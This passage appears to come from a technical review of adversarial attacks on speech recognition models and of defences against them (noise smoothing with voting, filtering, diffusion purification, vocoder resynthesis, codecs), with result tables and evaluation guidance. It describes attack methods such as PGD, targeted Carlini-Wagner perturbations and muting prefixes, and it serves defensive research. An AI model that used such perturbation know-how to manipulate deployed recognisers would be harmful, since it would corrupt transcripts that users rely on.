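An image classifier can take a majority vote over labels, but this fails for whole transcripts because they rarely match. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts. They instead used ROVER, which aligns the transcripts and votes on each word. From "the rain to leeds", "a train to leeds" and "the train to leads", it would produce "the train to leeds", which matches none of the three. They also fine-tuned DeepSpeech 2 on noisy speech, because the noise alone ruined its transcripts.

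The attacks were adaptive, averaging gradients over 16 noisy passes and using the straight-through estimator when the defence included noise removal. PGD ran for 50 steps on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. The table gives WERs, which Olivier and Raj cap at 100%, for noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The last column gives the SNR that a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack needed.

| DeepSpeech 2 | No attack | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 25 dB | PGD, 20 dB | PGD, 15 dB | Targeted attack |
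|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 79% | 100% | 100% | 16 dB |
| Training on noise only | 13% | 46% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 15 dB |
| Training and added noise | 19% | 35% | 64% | 77% | 100% | 8 dB |
| Training, added noise and voting | 14% | 34% | 60% | 77% | 100% | 8 dB |

With the full defence, the targeted attack needed a perturbation about nine times as large, which is plainly audible. The WER reaches 100% as the budget grows, as it should. Voting recovered five percentage points on clean speech but at most four under PGD, so most of the protection came from the noise and the training.

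Averaging the gradients made only a modest difference. Against the trained defence, PGD without averaging gave a WER of 29% at 35 decibels and 66% at 20 decibels, while the adaptive version gave 34% and 70%. Another table in the paper gives 77% instead of 70%, apparently for the same setting. The attack could still be improved somewhat, since it raises the average loss over noisy copies and doesn't take the vote into account.

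Smoothing also offers something that no attack can, an upper limit on the damage. Suppose that, with probability p above one half, the noisy recogniser's output has a WER below k against some sentence. Olivier and Raj prove that this probability stays above one half for every perturbation with

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. (Their formula is equivalent but longer.) For σ = 0.02 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.026. In a three-second clip with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, this covers only perturbations with an SNR above 52 decibels, far quieter than any in the table. Even p = 0.999 lowers the figure only to 45 decibels. Estimating p reliably takes tens of thousands of passes per recording, which Olivier and Raj considered infeasible. The guarantee is sound, but their evidence of robustness at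 20 or 30 decibels comes from the attacks alone.

### Filtering, compression and resynthesis

Other defences avoid retraining by trying to remove the perturbation before the audio reaches the recogniser. Liao and colleagues tested a low-pass filter and three other defences on Whisper-small. WaveGuard transforms the audio, and AudioPure passes it through a diffusion model, a network that generates clean audio from noisy audio. PVP varies the numerical precision of the recogniser's calculations and, in this version, combines the results by voting.

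| Defence | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Muting prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 99.5% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 7.5% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 7.6% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 6.8% |
| PVP with voting | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 79.5% |

None of these attacks was adaptive, so the table shows how fragile existing perturbations are, not how well the defences work. The muting prefix, the clearest case, was nearly perfect on the undefended model and almost harmless after filtering. Wong and Shen suggest that a low-pass filter could be an effective defence against such prefixes. But an attacker could easily include the filter in the search, and a prefix trained through it might work again.

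The side effects of preprocessing also vary by language. On clean Mandarin recordings, AudioPure raised the character error rate from 6% to 28%. The same table lists a 6% error rate for recordings attacked with the muting prefix and then processed with AudioPure. One of these figures is probably wrong, because attacked recordings should not be so much easier to transcribe than clean ones.

Mehlman and colleagues defended DeepSpeech 2 by converting the audio to a mel spectrogram and resynthesising it with the WaveGAN vocoder. Their method, mel domain noise flooding, also adds noise to the spectrogram before resynthesis. On 100 recordings, resynthesis alone reduced the WER under PGD from 93.7% to 29.7% at a maximum change of 0.005, and from 113.5% to 41.7% at 0.01. Adding the noise gave 29.5% and 41.0%, so nearly all of the reduction came from the vocoder. The vocoder also raised the WER on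 clean audio from 12.7% to 17.6%.

Running the attack for 250 or 500 iterations changed little, so too few steps probably don't explain the result, but the gradient may still have been poor. The result measures the defence's robustness only if PGD computed its gradients through the vocoder and averaged them over the random noise. Otherwise, it measures how well perturbations computed for the undefended recogniser survive resynthesis.

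Neural codecs did well in the same limited sense. Against PGD that did not account for the defence and had a maximum change of 0.001, the codec Mimi reduced Whisper base's WER from 38.5% to 8.9%, and MP3 compression reduced it to 19.6%. On wav2vec 2.0, MP3 raised the WER from 10.1% to 17.5%. The neural codecs' apparent best setting largely disappeared under SoftVQ-PGD. Prescott and colleagues did not tune that attack for each codec, and they say it doesn't give the worst case either.

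### Training on several tasks

Das and Chau suggested that an encoder serving several tasks at once might be harder to control. Joint training with CTC helped only when the CTC branch was dropped for transcription. In that case, the target WER after 2,000 steps was at least 60%, compared with 50% for a decoder trained alone.

The attack needed no gradient through a preprocessing step and used the same branches as transcription, but it ended while the error rates were still falling. The experiment therefore shows that joint training can slow an attack. Running the attack from several random starts until the target WER levelled off would show whether joint training also changes the final target WER.

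### What to report

A WER under attack means little without the details of the attack. The evaluation should name the recogniser and its decoding method, because beam search and a language model can change which perturbations succeed. It should specify the exact loss or feature layer used in the objective, and the perturbation budget, including how it is measured, how the audio is scaled and which part of the recording it covers. The number of steps, step size and number of restarts show how thoroughly the attack searched for a perturbation. The test set and the clean WER show how much of the error the attack added. For a defended model, the evaluation should also state whether the gradients passed through the defence, and what approximation was used, if any.

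| Item | Xie and colleagues, PGD baseline | Olivier and Raj, smoothing | Prescott and colleagues, SoftVQ-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | wav2vec 2.0 Large, CTC | DeepSpeech 2, CTC with greedy decoding | Whisper base and wav2vec 2.0 Base |
| Objective | CTC loss on the true text | recognition loss on the true text | cross-entropy or CTC loss on the true text |
| Budget | energy, SNR of 20 dB within three seconds | largest change, set from an SNR of 10 to 35 dB | largest change of 0.0001 to 0.02, audio scaled to a peak of 1 |
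| Steps | 40 of 0.2ε | 50 | 100 of 0.025ε |
| Restarts | none mentioned | none mentioned | none |
| LibriSpeech test recordings | 859 to 1,850 | 100 | 500 |
| WER without attack | 2% | 14% with the full defence | 5.3% and 3.9% without a codec |
| Adaptive | no defence to adapt to | yes, averaged over 16 passes | yes, through a softened codebook choice |
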